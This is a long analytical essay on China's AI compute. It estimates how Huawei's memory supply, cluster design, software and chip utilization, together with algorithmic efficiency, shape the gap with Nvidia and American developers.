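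Huawei doesn't appear to expect enough Chinese HBM in 2027 either. Stan reports, citing anonymous sources, that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some of them to get it themselves. US rules forbid both companies to sell such memory to China. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, also acknowledged in September that the company couldn't meet demand even within China, according to 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026).

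Huawei has brought the launch of the Ascend 960DT forward to the first quarter of 2027 and plans to give it 288 GB of memory at 9.6 TB/s, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Epoch AI assumes that 950DTs, the previous model, have only 96 GB each if made in 2026, so the memory for 240,000 of them would be enough for 80,000 960DTs.

Huawei may get more bandwidth from Chinese memory by designing its own HBM. It plans to present a design at a conference in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). Wang and colleagues think custom HBM, which doesn't have to follow the industry's slow-moving standards, will let Huawei and CXMT catch up in bandwidth. Custom HBM wouldn't by itself increase their supply of stacks.

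### One chip for prompts and another for answers

Huawei's substitute for HBM is probably close to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones and laptops, which CXMT already makes in volume. Epoch AI infers this partly from a picture that appears to show the 950PR, in which the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C (128 GB) but half the bandwidth.

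Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode and training. A data centre can process a prompt on a 950PR and pass the intermediate results to a 950DT, which generates the answer. This works well only if the data centre has the right mix of chips for its users' requests.

Take the same 80-billion-weight model, and suppose each 950DT writes answers for 50 users at once. Leaving aside the stored conversations, the two kinds of chip spend this long on each request:

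| Request | 950PR time on the prompt | 950DT time on the answer | Mix needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a long document (10,000 tokens in, 500 out) | 1.6 s | 0.2 s | Eight 950PRs per 950DT |
| Reason through a hard problem (1,000 in, 10,000 out) | 0.16 s | 4 s | Twenty-five 950DTs per 950PR |

The 950PR is therefore very useful for summarising and searching long documents, but it adds little for work that produces a lot of text, such as long chains of reasoning, writing and revising code with AI agents, and generating trial answers in reinforcement learning. It can do this work, but when bandwidth is the limit it generates text at no more than 40% of the 950DT's speed. If demand shifts towards such work, extra 950PRs may stand idle while users wait for a chip with faster memory.

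By Epoch AI's estimates, the 950PR supplies 43% of the total arithmetic speed of Huawei's 2026 chips but only 31% of their total bandwidth.

Huawei charges about three times as much for the 950DT as for the 950PR, though they contain the same compute dies. 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价* puts the 950PR's price at more than 80,000 yuan, up from about 60,000 at the start of 2026. That is a rise of at least a third, even though the chip has no HBM. A likely reason is that ordinary DRAM is scarce too. Wang and colleagues found that CXMT's average DRAM price rose by about 57% in the first quarter.

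These prices also change a comparison with Nvidia. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT would cost $20,000, which would give it the same bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's $40,000 B300. At $37,000, it provides only about half as much bandwidth per dollar.

### What makes up the gap with Nvidia

Epoch AI separately estimated what Huawei could make with HBM from CXMT and XMC alone, leaving out the stockpile, smuggled memory and the 950PR. It then split Nvidia's lead into two ratios:

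Gap in compute = (Nvidia's usable HBM ÷ Huawei's) × (Nvidia's compute per GB ÷ Huawei's)

Usable HBM is the memory that ends up in finished chips, so the first ratio covers both wafer supply and yields. Replacing compute with bandwidth in the second ratio gives the bandwidth gap.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per GB | 2.7 times | 9 times |
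| **Total compute** | **about 200 times** | **about 100 times** |
| Bandwidth per GB | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| **Total bandwidth** | **71 times** | **32 times** |

China's memory supply grows nearly sevenfold, but the compute gap only halves because Nvidia's chips have much more computing power per gigabyte of memory. The gap is the product of two ratios, one for memory supply and one for computing power per gigabyte, so logarithms can show how much each contributes. By this measure, memory supply accounts for 81% of the gap in 2026 and 52% in 2028.

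Part of this change comes from Huawei's own plans. A 950DT with 96 GB provides 5.3 H100e per thousand gigabytes of memory. If the 960DT is twice as fast and has 288 GB, it will provide 3.5. Huawei would get more bandwidth and room for larger models, but fewer H100e from each gigabyte of memory, its scarcest input.

Nvidia's plans matter even more, because much of its predicted lead in compute depends on its own memory-saving workaround. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* forecast 1 TB of memory for Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, but Epoch AI assumes 256 GB because Nvidia may cut the amount sharply. With 1 TB and the same speed, each gigabyte would support about a quarter as much compute, and the gap in 2028 would be roughly 25-fold instead of 100-fold. If the larger chip were also twice as fast, the gap would be about 50-fold.

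The choice of unit changes the 2028 result by a factor of three. Huawei's domestic output would be about 1% of Nvidia's in arithmetic and 3.2% in bandwidth. The bandwidth gap is smaller because memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic, so a lead of three or four years makes less difference. Arithmetic is the better guide to most training and to prompt processing, while bandwidth is better for generating answers. Lennart Heim's comparison of "virtual employees" is mostly about running models, so a forecaster who tests it by counting H100e, which measures arithmetic, may exaggerate the American advantage.

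Huawei's actual output relative to Nvidia's also depends on the unit used. Across all the 2026 chips in Epoch AI's estimate, including those with foreign memory or no HBM, Huawei produces 3.8% as much arithmetic capacity as Nvidia but 5% to 6% as much memory bandwidth.

### Two tests of the memory limit

In one test of its conclusion, Epoch AI assumed that Huawei smuggles in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, which would raise Huawei's output from just under 1 million H100e to about 11 million.

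Epoch AI's cost estimate of over $40 billion assumes $15 per gigabyte. The Shenzhen broker's price works out to $110–170 per gigabyte for a stack of 24 to 36 GB, which would raise the total to roughly $300–440 billion. Prices might fall if smugglers could bring in that much memory, but the scenario looks even less plausible than Epoch AI suggests.

In the other scenario, China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and uses 30% of them for HBM. This is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. The 2 million figure is generous, since some estimates put the country's DRAM capacity at 1.4 million wafers. Epoch AI's rough calculation is that Huawei would make 12–18 million H100e in 2030, or 12–18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The calculation depends on guesses about the Ascend 980, for which Huawei has published no specifications.

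Both scenarios assume that Huawei can get enough logic dies. At the 12.7 H100e per wafer estimated earlier for the Ascend 950, 11 million H100e would take about 72,000 SMIC wafers a month before packaging losses. That is nearly all the advanced capacity Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to have in 2027, so at this scale the supply of logic dies could limit output before memory does. Epoch AI acknowledges that its figures would then be upper limits, which strengthens its conclusion that more memory alone won't close the gap.

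### When the bottleneck moves again

Epoch AI describes the cause of Huawei's gap with Nvidia as shifting from memory supply towards chip performance by 2028. Memory could still be the binding constraint on Huawei's own output that year, because its supply of logic dies may be several times what Chinese HBM can support.

A forecaster can estimate when this will change from the spare capacity and the growth of each input:

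Years until the bottleneck moves = ln(R) ÷ [ln(m) − ln(l)]

Here R is the output that logic allows divided by the output that memory allows, m is the factor by which memory supply grows each year, and l is the factor for logic. In Patel and colleagues' baseline, Ascends get at most 20,000 SMIC wafers a month, enough for about 3 million H100e a year. If domestic memory allows 1 million in 2028, R is 3. Suppose logic capacity grows by a third each year, the rate they expect for SMIC between 2026 and 2027. If memory supply doubles every year, logic becomes the limit after 2.7 years, around the start of the 2030s. If it quadruples every year, this happens after one year.

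Even a correct forecast that HBM limits Chinese AI chips will therefore stop holding once HBM supply catches up with the supply of dies. Until then, faster growth at CXMT adds compute almost in proportion, and extra lithography adds little to the output of chips with HBM. Afterwards, more HBM adds nothing unless SMIC can supply more dies or Huawei changes the design. Forecasters will then overestimate China's compute if they extend the earlier trend, and will miss the new bottleneck if they still treat lithography as irrelevant.

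## Large clusters of weaker chips

A developer that can't get faster chips can connect more of them. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips on either side of the Pacific, so the result depends on how much of their speed survives when they work together:

Useful compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of peak arithmetic that goes into the model. The rest is lost while chips wait for memory or for each other, or sit idle after a failure. A count in H100e covers only the first two terms.

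### How chips share one job

Developers usually combine several ways of dividing the work:

- **Data parallelism:** Groups of chips hold copies of the model and process different text. After each step they average their corrections to the weights.
- **Pipeline parallelism:** Each group of chips holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group.
- **Tensor parallelism:** Several chips share the arithmetic of one layer and must combine their partial results before the next layer can start.
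- **Expert parallelism:** A mixture-of-experts model has many sub-networks ("experts") and uses only a few for each token. Different chips hold different experts, and each token travels to the ones it needs.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer of a model across several chips, which exchange data so often that developers keep them close together. In *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), Huawei's engineers split each layer across eight chips, the number in one Ascend server.

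A scale-up domain is the set of chips that a data centre's fastest network connects. In Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s) and receive as much, even when all the others do the same. Epoch AI puts each chip's speed outside the rack at 100 GB/s.

### Nvidia's rack and Huawei's larger systems

Huawei builds much bigger domains out of weaker chips. The table uses Epoch AI's one-way link speeds and the H100e values from earlier sections.

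| System | Chips | Link per chip | H100e | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | 180 | Full speed between all chips |
| CloudMatrix 384 (Ascend 910C) | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | 303 | Full speed between all chips |
| Atlas 950, as sold | 1,024 | 1.0 TB/s | 517 | Racks of 64 chips |
| Atlas 950, maximum | 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s | 4,137 | Racks, then groups of 1,024 chips |

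The CloudMatrix 384 fills 16 racks, 12 of which hold the chips. *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for these systems, describes one level of switches that connects the eight chips in a server and another that connects the servers. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes two slower networks that link the system to other CloudMatrix systems and to the rest of the data centre.

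On paper, the CloudMatrix has 1.7 times the compute of Nvidia's rack, so it does more useful work as long as its utilization is at least 59% of Nvidia's. Its links are slower, but its chips are slower by a larger factor, so a 910C has about 40% more link bandwidth than a Blackwell chip relative to its arithmetic speed.

The 8,192-chip system is harder to judge because Huawei can't give every pair of chips full speed at that size. The 1 TB/s in the table is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, but data bound for distant chips then has to share higher-level links. If a chip sent equal amounts of data to all the others, less than 1% would stay in its rack and 87.5% would leave its group of 1,024 chips.

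Estimating the effect on speed requires the bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has published neither this nor the bandwidth between pairs of chips. For example, if the top layer could carry only a quarter of what the chips can send, each chip would get 0.25 TB/s when all of them sent data between groups.

An uneven network can still work. Google connects 9,216 of its own AI chips in a network where the distance between chips also matters. But developers have to assign work to chips carefully, and Huawei's software for doing so is less mature.

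### What Huawei had shipped by December 2026

Huawei first exhibited a working Atlas 950 in July 2026, with 1,024 chips (李, *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒”*, 2026). The version Huawei sells through its cloud service is the same size, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). That service opened in China on 30 September and to foreign customers on 30 November.

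The Atlas 950 has shipped, but at an eighth of its advertised maximum of 8,192 chips, and Huawei doesn't appear to have announced a customer with a system that size. 中财网's *华为昇腾超节点规模商用 国产算力进入系统级优化时代* (2026) mentions a pool of about 10,000 cards at China Telecom, which could be ten smaller systems on an ordinary network.

The first cluster with 950DTs, the version with faster memory, began operating only in November. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) puts its cost at 1 billion yuan. Huawei was quoting 250,000 yuan for a 950DT, so that sum would buy at most 4,000 chips.

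Huawei said in September that customers had installed more than 1,000 of its older CloudMatrix systems, which are based on the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If all of them are full-sized, with 384 chips each, they contain at least 384,000 chips.

### Why sparse models suit large domains

Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, released a mixture-of-experts model called LongCat-2.0 in June 2026. It has 1.6 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fit on twelve 950DTs with 144 GB each. The model uses only about 48 billion weights for each token, but when many users send requests at once, each step needs nearly every expert, so each chip has to read almost all the weights it holds.

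Spreading the experts over more chips shortens that step:

| 950DTs sharing the model | Weights per chip | Time to read them |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 133 GB | 33 ms |
| 384 | 4.2 GB | 1 ms |
| 8,192 | 0.2 GB | 0.05 ms |

The chips also have to send each token to its experts and collect the results. If the model had 60 layers with experts, that would mean 120 exchanges per step. Huawei gives a delay of 3 microseconds for the Atlas 950, so the exchanges would take about 0.4 milliseconds. Going from 12 chips to 384 therefore saves a lot of time, but going from 384 to 8,192 saves little, because the exchanges then take longer than the reading. Few models have enough experts to fill 8,192 chips.

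The messages are small, which suits Huawei's links. Epoch AI cites a Huawei figure that 96% of them are two bytes long, so latency matters more than bandwidth.

Uneven demand for experts is a bigger problem. If one chip holds several heavily used experts, the other chips sit idle until it finishes. *Pangu Pro MoE* describes a model that sorts its experts into groups and uses the same number from each group for every token. This cut the imbalance between chips by more than half, but it also restricted which experts the model could combine.

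Dense models, which use all their weights for every token, gain much less from a large domain. Chips that split a dense model's layers between them have to exchange large partial results at every layer, so spreading a layer over distant racks soon adds more communication time than it saves in computation. A model that fits on one chip gains nothing from the network, though a data centre can still run many copies of it.

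### Electricity, optical parts and failures

Nvidia connects the chips in its rack with copper cables, which need little power but work only over about a metre at these data rates. Huawei uses electrical links within each rack and optical links between racks (陶, 2026, *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*). Optical modules, which convert electrical signals into light and back, use extra power and add parts that can fail.

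Huawei's next system shows how much power conventional optical links use in a large cluster. It connects 4,096 Ascend 960 chips and places the optics close to the processors. Huawei says that 5,500 of these new optical units replace 40,000 conventional modules and save more than 550 kilowatts. By those figures, a conventional design would have needed about ten modules per chip, which would have used over 134 watts per chip more than the new units.

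SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 draws about 560 kilowatts, compared with about 145 for Nvidia's Blackwell rack. Per H100-equivalent of compute, Huawei's system uses 1.85 kilowatts and Nvidia's uses 0.81, a ratio of 2.3. This is well above the minimum of 1.4 implied by SMIC's lower transistor density because it also reflects optics, switches and differences in chip design.

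SemiAnalysis argued that this inefficiency matters less in China, where power is plentiful. The extra electricity does cost little compared with the chips. At $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, it adds about $730 a year per H100e. That is about 3% of the purchase price of an Ascend 950PR, the cheaper version of Huawei's current chip, which costs more than $23,000 per H100e.

The national totals are manageable too. Huawei's entire 2026 output would draw 1.6 gigawatts at the CloudMatrix's efficiency, or about 0.15% of China's average electricity use. Matching Nvidia's output would take about 43 gigawatts, close to 4%. Supplying that much power at a few sites would be much harder, but China would run out of chips long before it ran out of power. Cheap electricity makes inefficient chips affordable to run but doesn't increase the number available, so it would narrow the gap only if American companies had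 chips that they couldn't power.

Failures also become more frequent as clusters grow. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 chips, the run stopped 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Huawei puts the time between hardware failures in the Atlas 950 at 300 hours for 1,000 chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026). If the failure rate grows in proportion to the number of chips, 8,192 chips would have a failure every 37 hours, and 50,000 chips would have one every 6 hours.

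Huawei also says its cloud service can restore operations within 10 minutes, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). At that speed, a 50,000-chip run would lose about 3% of its time, plus any time spent repeating work. These are Huawei's own figures, and real clusters may do worse. Even a loss three times as large would matter less than ordinary variation in utilization.

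### Huawei's software and what it does to utilization

Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, software that has been used and debugged for many years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, includes the basic operations that models use, a compiler that arranges them for the chip, and HCCL, a library that manages communication between chips.

CANN supports many of the same tools as CUDA, but less completely. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of running models on Ascends, examined the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models. Much of that version's code was written separately, and it has only some of the features available on Nvidia chips, depending on the release.

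Differences in serving software can matter more than differences in hardware. Epoch AI cites a test in which two serving programs ran on the same Nvidia rack at the same response speed. One produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip and the other 9,228, nearly a fivefold difference. By comparison, a Blackwell chip's rated speed is only about three times that of a 910C.

Huawei made CANN open source in 2025, and 陶 reports more than 3,500 active developers a month. The Ascend 950 also has new circuits that support the way programmers write code for Nvidia chips. Epoch AI thinks Chinese labs could improve CANN quickly by reporting problems and contributing fixes. But it also thinks that CANN is still years behind CUDA and that the labs use Nvidia chips when they can get them.

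The available training figures suggest that large clusters of weaker chips are moderately less efficient. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30% utilization on about 6,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, while large runs on Nvidia chips often reach about 40%. If those rates applied to all the chips both companies make in 2026, Huawei's total computing power would fall from 3.8% of Nvidia's to 2.9% once utilization is counted.

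### Which models Chinese developers trained on domestic chips

DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI. *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's next flagship, V4-Pro, released in April 2026, used domestic chips only for inference.

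Two months later, LongCat-2.0 showed that a Chinese company could train a model of the same size on domestic hardware.

| Model | Use of domestic chips |
|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE (Huawei, 2025) | Full training on about 6,000 Ascends |
| DeepSeek R2 | Failed attempt at training on Ascends |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | Inference only |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | Fine-tuning by another group on 128 Ascend 910Cs |
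| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan, 2026) | Full training and inference, on a cluster of about 50,000 chips |

The fine-tuning of V4-Flash is weak evidence about training from scratch. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a stable run of 800 steps, which could have covered at most 0.84 billion tokens. LongCat-2.0 was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens, over 40,000 times as many.

*LongCat-2.0*, Meituan's description of its own model, states that the company trained and deployed the model entirely on "AI ASIC superpods" and never had to return to an earlier version of it. Meituan doesn't name the chip supplier, but Shen notes that it used Huawei's HCCL library. China Economic Review's *China’s Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026) reports that the cluster had 50,000 Chinese-made processors.

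Meituan reports that the model scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, compared with 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On difficult science questions, it scored 88.9, while the American models in the same comparison scored between 91.3 and 94.3.

Meituan had to do a lot of engineering to train LongCat-2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. 杨 (2026) reports in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* that the company cut daily failures by more than 70% and raised utilization by a factor of 1.5. Final utilization was over 30%, according to xyzlabs in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*.

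That 30% is hard to reconcile with Meituan's other numbers. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token:

6 × 48 billion weights × 35 trillion tokens ≈ 10²⁵ operations

Meituan says the run took "millions of accelerator-days". If that means at least 2 million, each chip averaged no more than about 58 trillion useful operations per second, which is 7% of a 910C's peak speed. The reported speed of just over 1 trillion tokens a day on 50,000 chips implies about 9%.

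Possible explanations are that Meituan used slower chips than the 910C or counted each of the two dies in a package as an accelerator. The calculation also leaves out some of the arithmetic for long texts, and the 30% may describe only the best part of the run. H100s at 40% utilization would have needed about 300,000 chip-days for the same work, so Meituan used around seven domestic accelerators for every H100 it would have needed. Based on peak speeds, it would have needed only 1.3 910Cs per H100, or 1.7 if the 910Cs ran at 30% utilization.

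LongCat-2.0 is strong evidence that Chinese chips can train large models. It doesn't show that they train them as efficiently as their specifications imply, so forecasters who convert Chinese chips into H100 equivalents may be overestimating their value for training.

### What a cluster can replace

Clustering can make up for weak chips in a single project by giving a model more memory and computing power than any one chip has. Meituan's run shows that the difficulties of clustering are manageable with tens of thousands of chips. The Ascend 950 is half as fast as an H100, but that doesn't imply that China can't train a particular model.

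Each large cluster leaves fewer chips for other projects. Matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B300s would take about 660,000 Ascend 950s, assuming 40% utilization for Nvidia and 30% for Huawei. That is more than 60% of the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Better networks and software can get more work out of weaker chips, but the gain is limited. Even if Huawei's chips reached 100% utilization while Nvidia's stayed at 40%, Huawei's 2026 output would do less than a tenth as much useful work as Nvidia's.

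## Doing more with less compute: algorithmic efficiency and distillation

Networks and software determine how many useful operations a developer gets from its chips. How capable the resulting model is also depends on the training methods, because better methods reach the same performance with fewer operations. Forecasters combine the two in effective compute:

E = C × A

C is physical compute, here the number of operations in one training run, and A is algorithmic efficiency. To measure A, researchers fix a level of performance and compare how much compute developers needed to reach it in different years:

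A = compute needed with base-year methods ÷ compute needed with current methods

If reaching a certain test score took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 and 10²⁴ in 2026, A would have risen from 1 to 10, and a developer with 10²⁵ operations in 2026 could match a model that would have taken 10²⁶ in 2024.

### How fast methods improve

Developers improved their methods and bought more chips at the same time, so researchers need a statistical model to separate the two effects. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They compared the models' loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen, and fitted this formula:

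Loss = a ÷ (N × e^(g·t))^α + b ÷ (D × e^(h·t))^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and t is the number of years since the base year. The rates at which better methods make each weight and each token more effective are g and h, and a, b, α and β are constants. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so A grows at the rate g + h. By this estimate, A doubled every 8.4 months, or grew 2.7-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval is about 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

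The estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but later stages now matter a great deal. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Benchmarks test the finished model, so they capture these gains, but no single benchmark works for long. Weak models score near zero on it and strong ones near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 38 benchmarks through the results of 179 models by assuming that:

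Score = σ(s × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that converts any number into a score between 0% and 100%, and s sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The fit places all models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI uses the same approach, with different units, for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The next step was to work out how much of the rise in capability came from compute. Meta had trained several sizes of each generation of its Llama models with the same recipe, so differences within a generation show what extra compute does by itself. Capability rose by k = 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Better methods had to explain the rest of the improvement among leading models, 0.297 a year:

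Annual gain in A = exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This sixfold gain is in the middle of a very wide range, which Ho and colleagues put at 1 (no gain) to 50. The estimate of k comes from only three generations with four models each, and small changes in it have large effects because the gain depends exponentially on k. The Llama 2 models imply a fourfold gain. The Llama 3.1 models imply a twentyfold gain, a figure that Ho and colleagues themselves distrust. By comparison, the high end of ChinaTalk's range for China's total compute is less than three times the low end.

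### Methods that work better at scale

Both estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without particular innovations. The 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but the team could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, even after adding innovations that other researchers had measured.

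Much of the missing gain appears to come from the switch to transformers, the design behind today's language models. Transformers process all the tokens in a passage together, while the earlier LSTM networks read them one at a time. In the experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a low level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the compute levels of 2023 and got a total gain of 3,360-fold:

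- Switching from LSTMs to transformers: 352-fold
- Balancing model size and training data better: 3.7-fold
- Everything else they counted: 2.6-fold

The study extrapolates a long way, since the largest model in its experiments had 29 million weights, and the result is sensitive to how LSTMs would have performed at sizes nobody trained. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

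The measured growth in A also depends on the baseline. If a developer trains the same modern design with more compute every year, A appears to grow by 63% a year against an LSTM but not at all against an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who projects the 63% figure forward is partly counting compute growth twice.

Scale dependence means a country with less compute may gain less from the same published method. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. The effect is probably much smaller between the United States and China. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which sparse experts make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations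 and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. If the benefit grows steadily between those points, a fivefold gap in compute becomes a sixfold gap in effective compute. In this example, a university with 10²⁰ operations would miss nearly all of the benefit, but a Chinese company with 10²⁵ would get most of it.

### Small training runs and large research budgets

Some of the best evidence on recent progress comes from Anthropic. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026 by the company's chief science officer, states that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), though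 a reply there points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its rivals but acknowledges that it can't see their data.

Kaplan's claim about algorithms is hard to check from outside. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1-fold a year in the compute used for notable training runs. If methods improved sixfold a year, they would account for 56% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Across the full range of 1-fold to 50-fold a year, their share would range from zero to 73%. Ho and colleagues found that growth in compute contributed more than better methods did from 2012 to 2023.

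Progress may also have sped up since then. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Loss falls with more compute as well as with better methods, so this can't be treated as a sevenfold acceleration in A.

Chinese developers have enough chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. At 30% utilization, about 43,000 H100s could finish one in 90 days. That is just over 2% of the compute ChinaTalk estimates is inside China. By the calculation in the previous section, Meituan's LongCat-2.0 took about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many. If the size of one training run were all that mattered, chip shortages would hardly limit China.

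Yet Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic's spending helps explain why. At 40% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s would cost about $140 million. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, about 70 times as much. Some of that pays for serving customers, but Anthropic also needs chips to find the methods that keep its training runs small.

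Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, represents the role of compute in research with a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

Speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With equal labour, a country with five times as much research compute would improve its methods about twice as fast. The other country would need 3.7 times as much research labour to keep up. These figures rest on one possible choice of exponents and ignore ideas that researchers can copy from abroad. Gundlach and colleagues give another reason why research needs compute. An innovation that helps only in large runs may look useless in small ones, so a laboratory with few chips may never discover it.

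Fewer chips mean fewer experiments, which slows growth in algorithmic efficiency unless Chinese developers can adopt methods that others discovered. A forecaster who multiplies China's compute by a fixed trend in algorithmic efficiency therefore misses part of the effect of a chip shortage.

### Who gains from a better method

A more efficient method helps leading developers as well as followers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect reduces the investment needed for a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, partly because hardware had become cheaper. The performance effect raises what a developer can achieve with the same investment. A leader with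 more compute can therefore develop new capabilities while followers reach the ones it already had.

Whether the gap in effective compute changes depends on who has the better methods:

E of leader ÷ E of follower = (C of leader ÷ C of follower) × (A of leader ÷ A of follower)

Suppose the leader's training run uses 10²⁶ operations and the follower's uses 2 × 10²⁵, and neither gets more compute for a year.

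| Situation | Leader's E | Follower's E | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, both with A = 1 | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 |
| A year later, both with A = 6 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 5 |
| A year later, follower with A = 12, leader with A = 6 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 |
| A year later, leader with A = 12, follower with A = 6 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 10 |

When both countries use the same methods, the follower passes the leader's starting level within a year, but the ratio between them stays at five. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate A to predict when China can train a model as good as today's best, but not to predict the ratio. The same ratio means a shorter lag when methods improve faster.

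The follower can narrow the gap by developing more efficient methods than the leader's. Methods twice as efficient would halve the leader's fivefold advantage in effective compute. To draw level, the follower would need methods five times as efficient, equivalent to about 11 months of progress if efficiency improves sixfold a year. It would also have to prevent the leader from copying them.

Chinese companies are badly placed to narrow the American lead through secret methods, because several of them release their models' weights and describe their methods in detail. American companies share much less. Pilz and colleagues observed in 2023 that leading developers had become reluctant to publish, so their improvements spread mainly through leaks, departing staff and independent discovery. The AI Futures Project thinks leaks are common enough to prevent a large lead in methods. If they are not,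 secrecy is more likely to widen the American lead than to narrow it.

The leader's advantage shrinks where extra performance stops being useful. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so more compute adds almost nothing there. A follower can catch up completely on such tasks. But Pilz and colleagues expect even a small lead to matter in direct contests such as financial trading, where a slightly faster program can take most of the profit.

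### What DeepSeek and Moonshot saved

DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, have published enough about some of their models to show where they saved compute. The table gives estimates of their training operations, calculated the same way as for LongCat-2.0, along with Epoch AI's ECI scores.

| Model | Total weights | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Operations | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
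| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, July 2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
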